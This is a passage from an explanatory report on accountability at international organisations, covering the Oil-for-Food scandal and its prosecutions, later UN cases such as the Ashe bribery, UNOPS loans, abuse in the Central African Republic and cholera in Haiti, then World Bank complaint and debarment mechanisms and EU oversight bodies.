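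The UN's Board of Auditors, which sits outside the secretariat, did no better. It spent about $1 million auditing the programme, concentrated on whether the accounts were accurate, and found no fraud. Checking the accounts for accuracy would not detect an overpriced contract if the payment matched the invoice.

### The contracts to run the programme

Politics influenced the UN's choice of contractors from the start. In 1996 the secretariat broke its own rules when it chose BNP, Saybolt and Lloyd's Register, a British firm that inspected imports. Alexander Yakovlev, a Russian purchasing officer at the UN, asked another bidder for a bribe, although investigators found no evidence that the company paid. He also took nearly $1 million from companies seeking other UN contracts.

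The most damaging case concerned Cotecna, a Swiss company that in late 1998 won the contract to inspect imports. It had employed Kofi Annan's son Kojo, who told the inquiry he had no part in the bid. Telephone records showed that Kojo had called the UN's purchasing department that autumn. The inquiry found no credible evidence that Kofi Annan had influenced the choice, and not enough evidence to show that he knew Cotecna was bidding. It criticised him for failing to order a proper investigation when newspapers raised the conflict of interest in January 1999. Two of the inquiry's own investigators resigned in 2005, reportedly because they thought it had been too lenient with him.

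Iraq had also tried to bribe Secretary-General Boutros-Ghali. In 1996 it paid more than $1 million to two middlemen, Samir Vincent and Tongsun Park, intending part of the money for him. The inquiry found no evidence that he received any of it or knew of the plan, and he denied both.

### Annan, his deputy and the Council

The inquiry mainly criticised Annan for poor supervision. He and his deputy, Louise Fréchette, knew about the kickbacks by early 2001, yet none of the regular reports he signed for the Council mentioned them. Annan replied that the sanctions committee had run the programme and that Sevan in effect worked for it. He called the programme one of the most "transparent" he had seen, and believed he had acted properly. But he had appointed Sevan and could have removed him. He later accepted that the Council should have received the details.

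Fréchette was Sevan's formal supervisor, but she told investigators that in practice it "never happened that way". Sevan dealt directly with Annan and Annan's chief of staff, Iqbal Riza, who also played down his own role. Fréchette admitted that, in hindsight, she should have asked more questions. When the management report came out in September 2005, Annan told the Council he would not resign, PBS reported.

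Volcker also blamed the Council and the member states, according to UN News' *No single nation can match UN; credibility must be restored, says Volcker* (2005). The inquiry concluded that "no one was in charge" because the Council had given Iraq too much freedom and kept day-to-day decisions in a committee of diplomats, most of whom had little experience running such a programme.

### Prosecutions

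The inquiry couldn't punish anyone. After its final report in October 2005, Annan asked governments to act against companies under their jurisdiction (UN News, *After final Oil-for-Food report, Annan calls for States to act*). The results varied widely by country.

| Country | Main cases |
|---|---|
| United States | Vincent pleaded guilty, and a jury convicted Park, who got five years. Oscar Wyatt, a Texan oilman, got a year and a day, and David Chalmers of Bayoil got two years. Vitol pleaded guilty in a New York court and paid $17.5 million. Chevron settled for $30 million. |
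| Britain | Weir Group, an engineering company, pleaded guilty and lost almost £17 million in fines and confiscated profits. Two former directors of Mabey & Johnson, a bridge builder, went to prison. |
| France | A court acquitted the oil company Total in 2013, but an appeals court convicted it in 2016 and fined it €750,000. |
| Australia | A public inquiry found that AWB, the country's wheat exporter, had paid about $220 million. Nobody faced criminal charges, though courts imposed civil penalties on three of its former leaders. |

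The Australian outcome is hard to defend, because AWB had paid more than any other supplier. The American cases went furthest, partly because some American laws apply to foreign companies that use American banks or sell shares in New York. American prosecutors played a similar part in the FIFA cases.

A New York grand jury indicted Sevan in January 2007, but he had returned to Cyprus, which did not extradite its citizens, and he never stood trial. Yakovlev, who was still in New York, pleaded guilty in August 2005 after Annan waived his immunity.

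### The reforms of 2005 and 2006

The UN opened an Ethics Office in January 2006 and adopted a policy to protect staff who report wrongdoing. It also extended its financial disclosure rule, which had covered only the most senior officials, to directors and staff who handled purchasing or investments. The UN had not enforced the earlier rule well. Tun Myat, who ran the programme's operations in Iraq, had failed to file his forms for five years without anyone noticing.

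Governments were less willing to give auditors real power. The inquiry had asked for an independent board in charge of all audits and investigations. The General Assembly instead created an Independent Audit Advisory Committee, which began work in 2008 and can only give advice. Governments also never created the post of chief operating officer that the inquiry had proposed. The Assembly would have appointed this officer, on the Security Council's recommendation, to run the administration while the Secretary-General concentrated on diplomacy.

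Part of the resistance was about who would control the UN. In April 2006 the Assembly's budget committee voted by 108 to 50 to hold back several of Annan's wider management reforms. The losing side included the United States, Japan and the European countries, which paid most of the budget. Developing countries feared that a Secretary-General with more freedom over money and posts would answer mainly to those donors. That fear was reasonable, but the vote also preserved a system in which governments could press for jobs for their own nationals.

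The most effective new body was the Procurement Task Force, a temporary unit the UN set up in January 2006. It found signs of fraud or corruption in contracts worth more than $600 million. Its work helped American prosecutors convict Sanjaya Bahel, another UN purchasing officer, of taking bribes. The UN let the task force close at the end of 2008.

### Who was responsible

Saddam's government designed the schemes, and companies paid the bribes. Responsibility for failing to stop them depends on which money is in question.

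The secretariat deserves much of the blame for the kickbacks. Sevan hid the best evidence, and Annan and Fréchette left what they did know out of their reports. A formal report naming companies and bank accounts would have been much harder for the sanctions committee to ignore than a customs expert's note about a high price. It might still not have led to action, because suppliers in dozens of countries were profiting and any Council member could have blocked a response.

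Better officials would have made less difference to the surcharges, since the oil overseers had told the committee about them. The United States and Britain showed that members could act when they wanted to by changing how the oil was priced.

Smuggling made up 82 per cent of Iraq's illicit income, and the secretariat had little power to stop it. It could have complained more loudly, but only governments could send inspectors to the borders or put pressure on Jordan, Turkey and Syria. American ships in the Persian Gulf stopped some of the smuggling by sea. On land, the United States accepted Jordan's and Turkey's trade for political reasons, just as Russia and France protected Syria's.

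## UN wrongdoing since 2010 and who could judge it

The Volcker committee could expose officials and companies but not punish them, which left punishment to whichever countries had jurisdiction over them. In later UN scandals, too, whether anyone was punished depended less on the harm done than on who had legal power over the people responsible.

| Case | Kind of wrongdoing | Who could judge it | Result |
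|---|---|---|---|
| Bribes to a General Assembly president | Corruption | American courts | Four years in prison for the man who paid |
| UNOPS loans | Corruption by one official, negligence by others | The UN, and later national courts | Dismissal, a $58.8 million debt and American criminal charges |
| Sexual abuse in the Central African Republic | Sexual violence, then institutional neglect | The soldiers' home countries | No charges in the French case |
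| Cholera in Haiti | Negligence | No court | An apology and a fund that governments barely paid into |

### What the 1946 Convention protects

The General Assembly adopted the Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations in February 1946, and more than 160 states have since joined it. Under the Convention, the UN is immune from "every form of legal process" unless it expressly waives that immunity in a particular case. UN staff are immune for what they say and do as part of their jobs. Those ranked assistant secretary-general or higher also have full diplomatic immunity while they hold office. Delegates of member states have immunity for their official acts, and a separate agreement with the United States gives ambassadors in New York wider protection.

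States had practical reasons for wanting this. The UN was about to settle in the United States, where a local judge could otherwise have frozen its bank accounts or demanded its files. Courts in dozens of countries might have ruled differently on the same UN decision, and all members would have had to share the cost of damages awarded by one member's court. Governments also wanted to protect their own delegates from arrest by an unfriendly host country.

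The Convention limits this protection. Immunity exists for the good of the organisation, not of the individual, so the Secretary-General must waive an official's immunity if it would obstruct justice and waiving it would not harm the UN's interests. Member governments have a similar duty to waive their delegates' immunity. Section 29 also requires the UN to provide "appropriate modes of settlement" for private-law disputes that its immunity keeps out of court. The UN meets this duty for suppliers through arbitration and has tribunals for its staff, but it has never built anything comparable for outsiders whom a peacekeeping mission harms on a large scale.

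### Bribes to the president of the General Assembly

The General Assembly elects a new president every year. The post carries prestige but little power, and the UN pays no salary for it, so a president from a small country often has to raise money elsewhere for staff and events. John Ashe of Antigua and Barbuda held the post from September 2013 to September 2014. According to Stanford's FCPA Clearinghouse, a database of American foreign-bribery cases, Francis Lorenzo of the Dominican Republic advised Ashe that year while serving as an ambassador.

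Ng Lap Seng, a property developer in Macau, wanted to build a conference centre there to host UN events. He paid the two diplomats more than $1.3 million in bribes, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chairman Of Macau-Based Real Estate Development Company Convicted At Trial*. In return, Ashe sent the Secretary-General a letter supporting the centre. The UN circulated the letter as an official document, and a later version named Ng's company. The letter made a private building project look like UN policy, although it did not commit the UN to anything.

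On 6 October 2015 prosecutors in New York charged Ashe, Lorenzo, Ng and three others, according to A&O Shearman's *United States v. John W. Ashe*. Lorenzo pleaded guilty and testified against Ng for more than a week. Ashe died before trial, in June 2016, when he dropped a barbell on his neck at home, according to Stempel's *U.S. jury finds Macau billionaire guilty in U.N. bribery case* (2017). In July 2017 a jury took seven hours to convict Ng on all six counts, and the judge later sentenced him to four years in prison.

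Immunity didn't block the case. Ng was a private businessman and had none. Lorenzo was an American citizen, and a diplomat can claim immunity from his own country's courts only for official acts. Ashe had left both his posts before he was charged, and a former diplomat also keeps immunity only for official acts. Prosecutors charged him with filing false tax returns that left out the bribes. Filing a personal tax return plainly isn't an official act, so they didn't have to argue about whether his letter to the Secretary-General was one.

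American law also covered bribery at the UN. Covington's *Macau Billionaire Convicted of Bribing UN Officials* (2017) lists the charges against Ng, which included violations of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act and "federal program bribery". The Act forbids bribing officials of international organisations as well as those of foreign governments, but at the time it applied only to people who paid bribes. The law on federal program bribery also covers people who take them, in any organisation that receives enough American federal money. An appeals court confirmed in 2019 that this law applies to the UN, so American funding of the UN had also given American prosecutors a way to police it.

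The UN cooperated. Its spokesman said it had disclosed thousands of documents and waived officials' immunity so that they could testify (Lee 2018). The court ordered Ng to pay the UN $302,000 in restitution as a victim of the crime.

This was corruption by representatives of national governments, not UN staff, and no Secretary-General could have dismissed Ashe or Lorenzo. In 2016 a panel appointed by then Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon recommended ethics and financial disclosure rules for Assembly presidents, according to an article reposted by Human Rights Voices. The Assembly adopted a code of ethics that September.

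In December 2018 another New York jury convicted Patrick Ho of bribery. Ho ran a Hong Kong think tank funded by a Chinese energy company. Prosecutors said his payments included $500,000 for Sam Kutesa, a Ugandan minister who had succeeded Ashe as Assembly president. Kutesa denied wrongdoing, and the prosecutors did not charge him.

### The UNOPS loans

The UN Office for Project Services (UNOPS) builds roads and clinics and buys supplies for governments and other UN bodies, and funds itself from the fees it charges them. *Former UN official awaits extradition to US on bribery charge* (Lynch, 2025) reports that UNOPS's reserves grew from $159 million in 2017 to $360 million in 2021. Its leaders decided to invest some of the reserves in housing and renewable energy, hoping to attract private investors.

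Vitaly Vanshelboim, a Ukrainian who had long been deputy head of UNOPS, ran the programme. Almost all the money in dispute went to organisations connected with one British businessman, David Kendrick. A charity run by Kendrick's daughter received $3.3 million to campaign for the oceans. Three companies received $58.8 million in loans for wind power in Mexico, other energy projects, and housing in Ghana, Kenya and Pakistan. The loans were unsecured, so UNOPS had no land or equipment to seize when the companies defaulted in April 2022. UNOPS's finance chief later testified that no houses had been built.

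While he was bringing these deals to UNOPS, Vanshelboim had private arrangements with Kendrick. United Nations Dispute Tribunal's *Vanshelboim v. Secretary-General of the United Nations* (2024) describes them:

- Kendrick sponsored the tennis career of Vanshelboim's youngest son. The UN valued the agreement at $1.2 million, which Vanshelboim called grossly exaggerated.
- He offered Vanshelboim an interest-free loan of up to $500,000 a year, with a ceiling of $2 million. Vanshelboim did not have to repay it until after he left the UN, and by January 2021 he had drawn about $278,000.
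- Money from Kendrick or his companies bought a Mercedes for Vanshelboim's wife.
- Kendrick also paid for furniture and house repairs, helped the eldest son move to Spain, and let Vanshelboim use his credit cards.

The UN put the total at at least $3.1 million. Vanshelboim admitted having the arrangements and not disclosing them, but said they had nothing to do with his job. His son wondered how anyone could offer him so much when he wasn't yet a good player, and Vanshelboim replied, "Part of my job is to make insane things happen." Kendrick has denied any wrongdoing.

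UNOPS had a committee to review investments, but Vanshelboim supervised most of its members, and few of them knew how to assess such deals. He pressed them to decide quickly and grew angry at questions. Grete Faremo, the Norwegian politician who headed UNOPS, had the final say but admitted she was "never deep in the operational details". She trusted Vanshelboim because colleagues credited him with saving UNOPS from bankruptcy years earlier and called him "Mr. UNOPS".

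UNOPS's senior managers ordered audits in 2021, and the UN's internal investigators, OIOS, interviewed Vanshelboim that December. The public heard about the losses in 2022 from Devex, a news site about aid, and from Mukesh Kapila, a former UN official who writes a blog. The New York Times then investigated. Faremo resigned in May 2022, accepting that the scandal had happened while she was in charge. Finland, which hosted the programme's office, froze its funding.

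The external auditors gave less warning. UNOPS's *Report on the implementation of the recommendations* (2025) records that its accounts for 2024 received an unqualified opinion from the UN's Board of Auditors for the thirteenth year in a row, a run that includes every year of the loans. An unqualified opinion means that the accounts are fairly presented and does not cover whether the loans were sound. The same board had found no fraud in the Oil-for-Food Programme.

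The UN dismissed Vanshelboim in January 2023, fined him a year's net pay and ordered him to repay $63.6 million. He challenged the financial penalties before the Dispute Tribunal, which hears cases between the UN and its staff. He argued that the committee and Faremo had approved the deals, so he had not caused the loss. The three judges agreed that others had approved the deals, but said those people had not known about his ties to Kendrick. They said that if he had disclosed those ties, the Secretary-General would either have refused permission or kept him away from the deals.

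The same reasoning led the judges to reduce the amount he owed to the $58.8 million that UNOPS had lent. The UN's figure also included $4.8 million in interest and fees, but without the misconduct UNOPS would never have made the loans or earned interest on them. The judges added that Faremo might also be liable, though there are no reports that the UN has recovered anything from her. Chris Lu, a former American ambassador for UN reform, told Lynch that there had been "gross negligence at the highest levels of UNOPS".

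The money may be hard to collect. The companies paid back about $6.2 million in 2021, which the UN had already set against interest and fees. If Vanshelboim handed over every dollar the UN says he received, he would cover about 5 per cent of his debt. The UN has withheld the paperwork he needs to draw his pension. In October 2025 the United Nations Appeals Tribunal (2025) referred his appeal to a full bench, which was still deliberating at the end of that month's session.

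The tribunal found fraud and "illegal gratuities" but said that bribery would require proof of an explicit exchange. American prosecutors allege such an exchange, accusing him of taking at least $2 million in return for steering more than $60 million to Kendrick's companies, according to Reuters (2025). Spanish police arrested him in Alicante in March 2025 on an American warrant. The law firm Willkie (2025) notes that part of the alleged bribes passed through American bank accounts. The use of American accounts also gave prosecutors jurisdiction in the FIFA cases.

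Spain's National Court approved his extradition that October. His lawyers argued that he had immunity and that the Americans needed the Secretary-General's consent. According to RUSSPAIN's *Spain Approves Extradition of Former UN Official to US in Bribery Case*, the court later confirmed its decision, with one of twenty judges dissenting. The dissenter wanted the UN to state officially that the former official had no immunity. The final decision lay with the Spanish government.

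Vanshelboim had a diplomat's immunity while he was an assistant secretary-general, but after his dismissal it covered only his official acts, which are unlikely to include private loans and tennis sponsorships. The UN could have removed the doubt by waiving whatever immunity remained. When Lynch asked whether it had done so, a spokesman would not say, but promised that the UN would cooperate with national authorities.

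### Sexual abuse by soldiers in the Central African Republic

In May and June 2014, UN staff in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, interviewed six boys who said that soldiers had sexually abused them in exchange for food or money. The boys lived in a camp for displaced people at the airport. Most of the soldiers they described were French. The Security Council had authorised the French force, but France commanded it, so its soldiers were not UN peacekeepers.

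Anders Kompass, a Swedish official at the UN human rights office in Geneva, gave the interview notes to French diplomats that July, and French prosecutors opened an inquiry within days. UN officials had the boys' accounts but took months to look for other victims or make sure the children were safe.

In April 2015 the UN suspended Kompass and began investigating him for leaking a confidential document. His superiors' one serious argument was that the notes contained the boys' names, but he had given the notes to the only government that could prosecute the soldiers. In May the Dispute Tribunal ordered the UN to lift the suspension.

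Ban Ki-moon appointed an independent panel under Marie Deschamps, a former judge of Canada's Supreme Court. In December 2015 the panel called the UN's response a "gross institutional failure" and cleared Kompass of wrongdoing. It also concluded that three senior officials, including the head of OIOS at the time, had abused their authority. The investigation into Kompass ended in January 2016 without a finding against him. He resigned a few months later, complaining of impunity for those who had failed to act.

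The French inquiry ended in January 2018, when judges dismissed the case without charging anyone. The soldiers had denied the accusations, and prosecutors had found the boys' statements too inconsistent to support a trial. Prompt and more careful interviews with the children might have produced better evidence, but might not have changed the outcome.

A government that lends troops to the UN also keeps the exclusive right to prosecute them for crimes committed on the mission. Few governments would send soldiers if a foreign court could try them, and in 2014 the Central African Republic hardly had working courts. But the soldiers' own governments have little to gain from a trial that embarrasses their army, and the witnesses live thousands of kilometres away.

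The UN can investigate, send soldiers home and withhold the money it pays for them. In 2016 its investigators interviewed 139 people who reported abuse around the town of Dekoa, in the Central African Republic. They identified 41 alleged perpetrators from Burundi and Gabon, then had to pass the files to those two governments. Earlier that year the Security Council had backed the removal of whole units where abuse was widespread, and in 2021 the UN withdrew Gabon's entire contingent of about 450 soldiers from the country.

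The UN recorded 102 allegations of sexual exploitation and abuse in its peacekeeping and political missions in 2024, compared with 100 in 2023 and 79 in 2022. The 2024 allegations involved 125 known victims, 27 of them children, and led to 65 paternity claims. The Democratic Republic of the Congo accounted for 44 of the allegations and the Central African Republic for 40. More allegations may mean more abuse or more willingness to report it. The UN now publishes the nationality of accused soldiers and any penalty their governments report, but it can't make a government prosecute.

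Treating the exchange of food for sex as sexual violence is more useful than treating it as corruption, because the remedies are criminal investigation and care for victims, not audits. Some campaigners do count it as corruption, since the soldier abuses a position of power. The officials who delayed had no known financial motive, and the panel faulted them for neglect and abuse of authority.

### Cholera in Haiti

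Haiti had no recorded cholera for at least a century before October 2010, when an outbreak began along the Artibonite river. It eventually killed about 10,000 people and made more than 800,000 ill. People soon suspected that it came from a UN base near Mirebalais, where peacekeepers had just arrived from Nepal. Cholera was circulating in Nepal, and sewage from the base could reach a stream that flows into the river.

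Several kinds of evidence supported that suspicion. Renaud Piarroux, a French epidemiologist, mapped the first cases and found they began close to the base and spread downstream. In 2011 geneticists compared bacteria from Haiti with samples from Nepal and found some that were almost identical. That May a panel of four experts chosen by the UN traced the outbreak to human waste in the stream. The panel hesitated to assign blame because Haiti's poor water and sanitation had helped the disease spread, so it attributed the outbreak to a "confluence of circumstances" and blamed no one. In 2013, after more genetic evidence appeared, the same experts wrote that peacekeepers from the base were the most likely source.

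In November 2011 lawyers filed claims with the UN for about 5,000 victims. They asked for clean water, an apology, and compensation of $100,000 for each death and $50,000 for each illness. The UN's agreement with Haiti provided for a standing commission to hear claims against the mission, but nobody had ever set it up. In February 2013 the UN replied that the claims were "not receivable" under Section 29, because considering them would mean reviewing political and policy matters.

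This reading is hard to accept. Polluting a river and making people ill is a standard basis for a private-law claim, and the UN compensates people when its trucks hit them. In 1965 it paid Belgium $1.5 million to settle claims over harm caused by peacekeepers in the Congo.

The possible cost explains the refusal better. Paying every victim what the claimants asked for would have cost about $41 billion, several times the UN's annual peacekeeping spending at the time. A General Assembly resolution caps such payments at $50,000 per person, but even under that cap the deaths alone could have cost $500 million. Governments might have stopped authorising missions in places with weak sanitation. Still, the UN could have negotiated a lump sum, as it did with Belgium, instead of refusing to consider the claims.

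The victims then sued in New York. In *Georges v. United Nations*, they argued that the UN could not claim immunity under the Convention while breaking its duty under Section 29 to offer a settlement. The American government intervened to defend the UN's immunity. The trial judge dismissed the case in January 2015, and an appeals court agreed in August 2016. The appeals court reasoned that under the Convention the UN loses its immunity only by waiving it, so it remains immune even if it breaks that duty. The Supreme Court's 2019 ruling in *Jam v. IFC* narrowed immunity for some international organisations, but it rested on a separate American law and did not change the UN's immunity under the Convention.

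The people this duty protects therefore can't enforce it. A UN body could ask the International Court of Justice for an opinion if a member state disputed the UN's reading of Section 29, but individuals have no such option. Haiti's government, which depended on the mission for security, did not pursue this route.

Criticism from inside the UN had more effect. In August 2016 Philip Alston, an independent expert who reported to the UN on extreme poverty, called its position "morally unconscionable, legally indefensible and politically self-defeating". On 1 December Ban apologised but did not accept legal responsibility. He said the UN had not done enough about the outbreak and was "profoundly sorry for our role".

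He also announced a $400 million plan, half for treatment and sanitation and half for the people worst affected. But he made contributions voluntary, and by 2020 governments had given about $21 million, or 5 per cent. That is roughly $26 for each person who fell ill, though most of the money went to community projects rather than individuals.

This was negligence, followed by a refusal to answer for it. No evidence suggests that anyone profited, but the harm was far greater than in the Ashe or UNOPS cases.

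### Whistleblowers and internal investigators

Kompass was punished for sending evidence outside the UN, and the rules still make that risky. A UN employee who suffers retaliation for reporting misconduct can complain to the Ethics Office. If the complaint looks plausible, OIOS investigates and the Ethics Office recommends a remedy. The policy mainly protects people who report internally. It protects people who go to the press only in narrow circumstances, such as when they need to prevent serious harm and internal channels have failed or are unsafe.

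Two rulings on 27 June 2025 about former employees of the UN's pension fund had different outcomes. In the United Nations Dispute Tribunal's *Applicant v. Secretary-General of the United Nations* (2025), a senior investment officer challenged his removal. According to XUNICEF News and Views' *A Tribunal Judgment Throws Light on a Deeper Management Issue at UNJSPF* (2025), the tribunal found that the fund had dismissed him in retaliation for warning about risky changes to its investment policy. It ordered the UN to take him back or pay him two years' net base salary, and to pay him a further $40,000 for harm.

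In *Ernest Edward Hunt v. Secretary-General of the United Nations* (2025), the United Nations Appeals Tribunal upheld the removal of an employee whose offences included giving confidential information to the media. An organisation has to keep some information secret, and that can reasonably include pension fund investments. But staff who have seen what happened to Kompass may not trust internal reporting channels either.

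A UN employee who wins a first ruling may lose on appeal. At its October 2025 session, the United Nations Appeals Tribunal decided four appeals and a cross-appeal by the Secretary-General in cases against staff. It granted one of the appeals in part and the rest in full. The tribunal hears many kinds of employment disputes, so these results don't measure how the UN treats whistleblowers. But an employee who wins at first may face another year or more of litigation against an employer with its own lawyers.

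OIOS still produces critical work, such as its 2026 audit of fraud prevention at UNHCR. But it can only investigate and recommend, and others decide what to do with its findings. OIOS finished its report on Vanshelboim in May 2022, five months after first interviewing him. The UN took another eight months to dismiss him, and his appeal was still undecided more than three years after the report.

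## The World Bank and the European Union as bodies with stronger checks

The cholera victims in Haiti could not find a court to hear their claims against the UN, but people harmed by a World Bank project can ask independent investigators to examine it. The European Union has a parliament that can dismiss its executive, as well as its own judges, auditors and prosecutors. Both bodies have had scandals involving senior figures, so they are a fair test of the claim that nobody can hold a large supranational body to account.

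### The Inspection Panel

The World Bank lends to governments, mostly in poorer countries, for projects such as dams and roads. In the late 1980s and early 1990s it faced a long campaign against a dam it was funding in India's Narmada valley. Bank Information Center's *The World Bank Group has a rare chance to fix its accountability system* credits campaigners and members of the US Congress with securing the creation of the Inspection Panel, which the Bank's board set up in 1993. Congressman Barney Frank had held hearings on the harm Bank projects caused.

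Two or more people in the country where a project takes place can complain to the World Bank's Inspection Panel if they believe the Bank broke its own policies and that this has harmed them or is likely to, according to the Panel's *How to File Complaint*. A local representative can complain for them, and in special cases a member of the Bank's board can also complain. Each of the Panel's three members serves a single five-year term, so they don't have to worry about being reappointed, unlike the committee chairs at FIFA.

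The Inspection Panel first checks whether a complaint is eligible. It can investigate only with the approval of the board, which represents the member governments. Once the board approves, the complainants may choose mediation instead, as the Panel's *Mandate and Procedures* explains. If the Panel investigates, it examines whether the Bank followed its own rules. If the Bank did not, its managers must respond with a plan of action.

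The Panel cannot order compensation or stop a project. The *Draft Report for Public Consultation* (2026), by a task force that the Bank's boards hired to study merging its complaint bodies, says that the Panel cannot even recommend a remedy, although its counterparts at other development banks can. The Panel also has only limited power to check whether managers carry out their plan.

A complaint can still change what the Bank does. In Uganda, residents reported that workers on a Bank-funded road had sexually abused girls. The Bank cancelled its funding for the project in December 2015, and the Panel's investigation later confirmed serious failures of supervision. The Bank then tightened its rules on sexual violence around building sites. It could act quickly because it controlled the money, whereas the UN had to leave action against the soldiers in the Central African Republic to their own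 governments.

The Panel receives only about six complaints a year. By May 2026 it had received 186, about projects in 56 countries, according to Inter Press Service's *The World Bank Wants to Change the Way It Manages Complaints* (2026). Harm is probably more common than that, because a separate complaints office under the Bank's own managers handles hundreds of cases a year. Borrowing governments do not have to tell residents that the Panel exists, and its rules for accepting complaints are stricter than those of similar bodies.

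In June 2026 the board decided to merge the Panel with the Bank's mediation service and the complaints office for its private-sector lending. The World Bank (2026) said the new body would report directly to the board and that existing protections would not weaken. But the board had not yet written the policy that would govern the new body. Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank accountability mechanisms merger* (2026) criticised the board for publishing the final report on the merger only after voting for it.

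A single director general will lead the new body. Daniel Bradlow and David Hunter, two law professors who helped set up the Panel, had argued that the Bank should keep a three-member panel to review its compliance because three people can resist pressure from managers better than one. The board may still include such a panel under the director general. Until the new body starts work, the old ones continue under their existing rules.

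### Suing the Bank's private lender

The International Finance Corporation (IFC), which belongs to the World Bank Group, finances companies. In 2008 it lent $450 million for a coal-fired power station in Gujarat, India, on condition that the operator protected the surrounding area. The IFC's complaints office, the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman, found that the IFC had not supervised the project properly. The IFC ignored the finding, according to Bradlow and Hunter.

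In 2015 local farmers and fishermen sued the IFC in Washington, where it is based. They used the ombudsman's audit as evidence and said that coal dust, ash and water from the cooling system had ruined much of the surrounding land and sea. The IFC replied that it was immune from suit.

An American law of 1945 gives international organisations the "same immunity" from lawsuits as foreign governments. That immunity was almost total at the time, but American courts can now hear some cases about a foreign government's commercial activity. The IFC argued that its immunity had stayed at the 1945 level. The US Supreme Court rejected this argument by seven votes to one in *Jam v. International Finance Corp* (2019). It ruled that an organisation covered by the law has whatever immunity foreign governments have today, unless its charter says otherwise. The UN has wider protection under its 1946 Convention,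 and an American court had already dismissed the Haitian claimants' case on that basis in *Georges v. United Nations*.

The villagers won on that point but lost the case. They could sue only if their claim was based on commercial activity in the United States, and the appeals court for the D.C. Circuit ruled in *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2021) that it was not. The judges compared it with an earlier case about a woman who bought a rail pass in the United States and was injured by a train in Austria. American courts could not hear her claim because the sale of the pass had not injured her. The judges reasoned that the villagers' injuries likewise came from the power station in India rather than from the loan decisions in Washington. In April 2022 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case again.

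This reasoning would defeat most similar claims, because a development bank usually approves a loan at headquarters and another organisation does the damage abroad. After a lower court ruled against the villagers in 2020, EJIL: Talk!'s *Jam v IFC before the D.C. District Court* predicted that there would not "even be a trickle" of successful suits. Bretton Woods Project's *Ending “absolute immunity” for the International Finance Corporation* (2022) is more hopeful, because the IFC can no longer claim absolute immunity and may face other challenges. The Supreme Court's ruling narrowed the IFC's immunity, but the villagers in Gujarat have not yet had a trial.

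The Bank's complaint bodies may help it stay out of court. The task force says they are important in supporting the institutions' legal immunities. A government or judge may be more willing to accept immunity if injured people can take their complaints elsewhere. The villagers in Gujarat went to the ombudsman first, which found in their favour, but the finding did not bring them a remedy.

### Banning corrupt contractors

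The Bank has much more power over the companies that work on its projects. It can ban, or "debar", a company from Bank-financed contracts without asking a court or a government.

The Bank's integrity office investigates a company and sends its evidence to a separate official, who can suspend the company and propose a penalty. The company can accept the penalty or appeal to a Sanctions Board, which considers the case from the beginning. Most bans have a minimum length and end only when the company has met conditions such as setting up proper controls against fraud.

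The figures below cover the Bank's 2025 financial year, from July 2024 to June 2025. The first three come from Mayer Brown's *The World Bank Group* (2026) and the last two from the lists in the World Bank's *Sanctions System Data Companion Fiscal Year 2025*.

| | Number |
|---|---|
| Complaints received | 4,268 |
| Complaints the investigators could act on | 371 |
| Investigations opened into outside parties | 65 |
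| Companies and people debarred | 28 |
| Further bans adopted from other development banks | 20 |

Cases take years, so the 28 debarments did not all come from that year's 65 investigations. Fraud, such as inventing experience in a bid, appeared in 64 per cent of the matters that reached the first decision-maker, and corruption in 28 per cent.

A company banned by the World Bank can also lose contracts with other development banks. Under a 2010 agreement, the World Bank and four regional development banks enforce each other's longer bans. After the Inter-American Development Bank banned Telconet, an Ecuadorian telecoms company, for 11 years over corruption, the World Bank banned it too.

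Since July 2006 the World Bank has sanctioned 850 companies and people over public-sector projects. Half did not contest the penalty, and another 263 settled. This may be because the evidence was usually strong, but a small company might also accept a short ban because fighting it would cost too much. Appeals can succeed, and the Sanctions Board cleared three respondents in the 2025 financial year.

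Debarment is a useful power that could have deterred some of the suppliers who paid kickbacks in Iraq. But the Bank cannot debar a minister who demanded a bribe, and has to pass evidence of the demand to national prosecutors. The 28 debarments also don't measure how much corruption there is in a group that commits more than $100 billion a year.

### The Doing Business rankings

Debarment applies to contractors and the Inspection Panel reviews projects, so neither covered the most damaging accusation against the Bank's own leaders in recent years, which was about a set of rankings.

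The World Bank's annual *Doing Business* report ranked about 190 economies by how easy their rules made it to run a company. Governments advertised good rankings and sometimes changed laws to improve them. In 2017 the Bank's staff calculated that China would fall from 78th place to 85th in the next edition. At the time, the Bank was asking its members for more capital and wanted China's support.

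In September 2021 the Bank published an investigation that its board had commissioned from the law firm WilmerHale. WilmerHale found that Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, and aides to Jim Yong Kim, then its president, had pressed the team to improve China's score. The team changed some of the data, and the published report ranked China 78th. WilmerHale also found improper changes to the data for Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan in the 2020 edition.

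Georgieva, who by then headed the IMF, denied wrongdoing. The IMF's board reviewed the evidence and decided in October 2021 that it did not conclusively show she had played an improper role. She kept her job, and the board gave her a second term in 2024. The Bank stopped publishing the rankings.

Nobody showed that the people involved had taken money, so the affair was political bias rather than corruption for private gain. Employees reported the problem internally in June 2020, more than two years after the China report appeared. WilmerHale heard that some had kept quiet because they feared retaliation. The Bank deserves some credit for hiring outside investigators and publishing their findings, but the main penalty fell on the report itself.

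### How the EU divides the work

The European Commission proposes EU laws and manages the budget. Four other bodies can check it, or the people who spend the EU's money:

| | Main power | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| European Parliament, which citizens elect every five years | Can dismiss the Commission by a two-thirds vote | Cannot dismiss a single commissioner |
| Court of Justice | Can annul EU decisions and fine member governments | Most citizens can reach it only through a national court |
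| Court of Auditors | Can trace EU money down to a farm or building site | Cannot punish anyone |
| European Public Prosecutor's Office | Can charge people with crimes against the EU budget | Works only in countries that have joined it |

The Court of Justice has also influenced the UN. In 2001 a Security Council committee listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as a supporter of terrorism, and the EU froze his assets as the Security Council required. He could not see the evidence or challenge it. In 2008 the Court annulled the EU's measure against him because it violated his rights. The Court had no authority over the Security Council, but the Security Council's members could see that European governments might no longer be able to enforce its sanctions lists. In 2009 the Security Council created the post of ombudsperson to review complaints from people on the list that included Kadi.

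### The fall of the Santer Commission

Every year the European Parliament decides whether to approve the Commission's handling of the budget. In December 1998 it refused to approve the accounts for 1996. Paul van Buitenen, a Dutch auditor at the Commission, had given members of the Parliament documents about fraud and favouritism. The Commission, under Jacques Santer of Luxembourg, suspended him on half pay.

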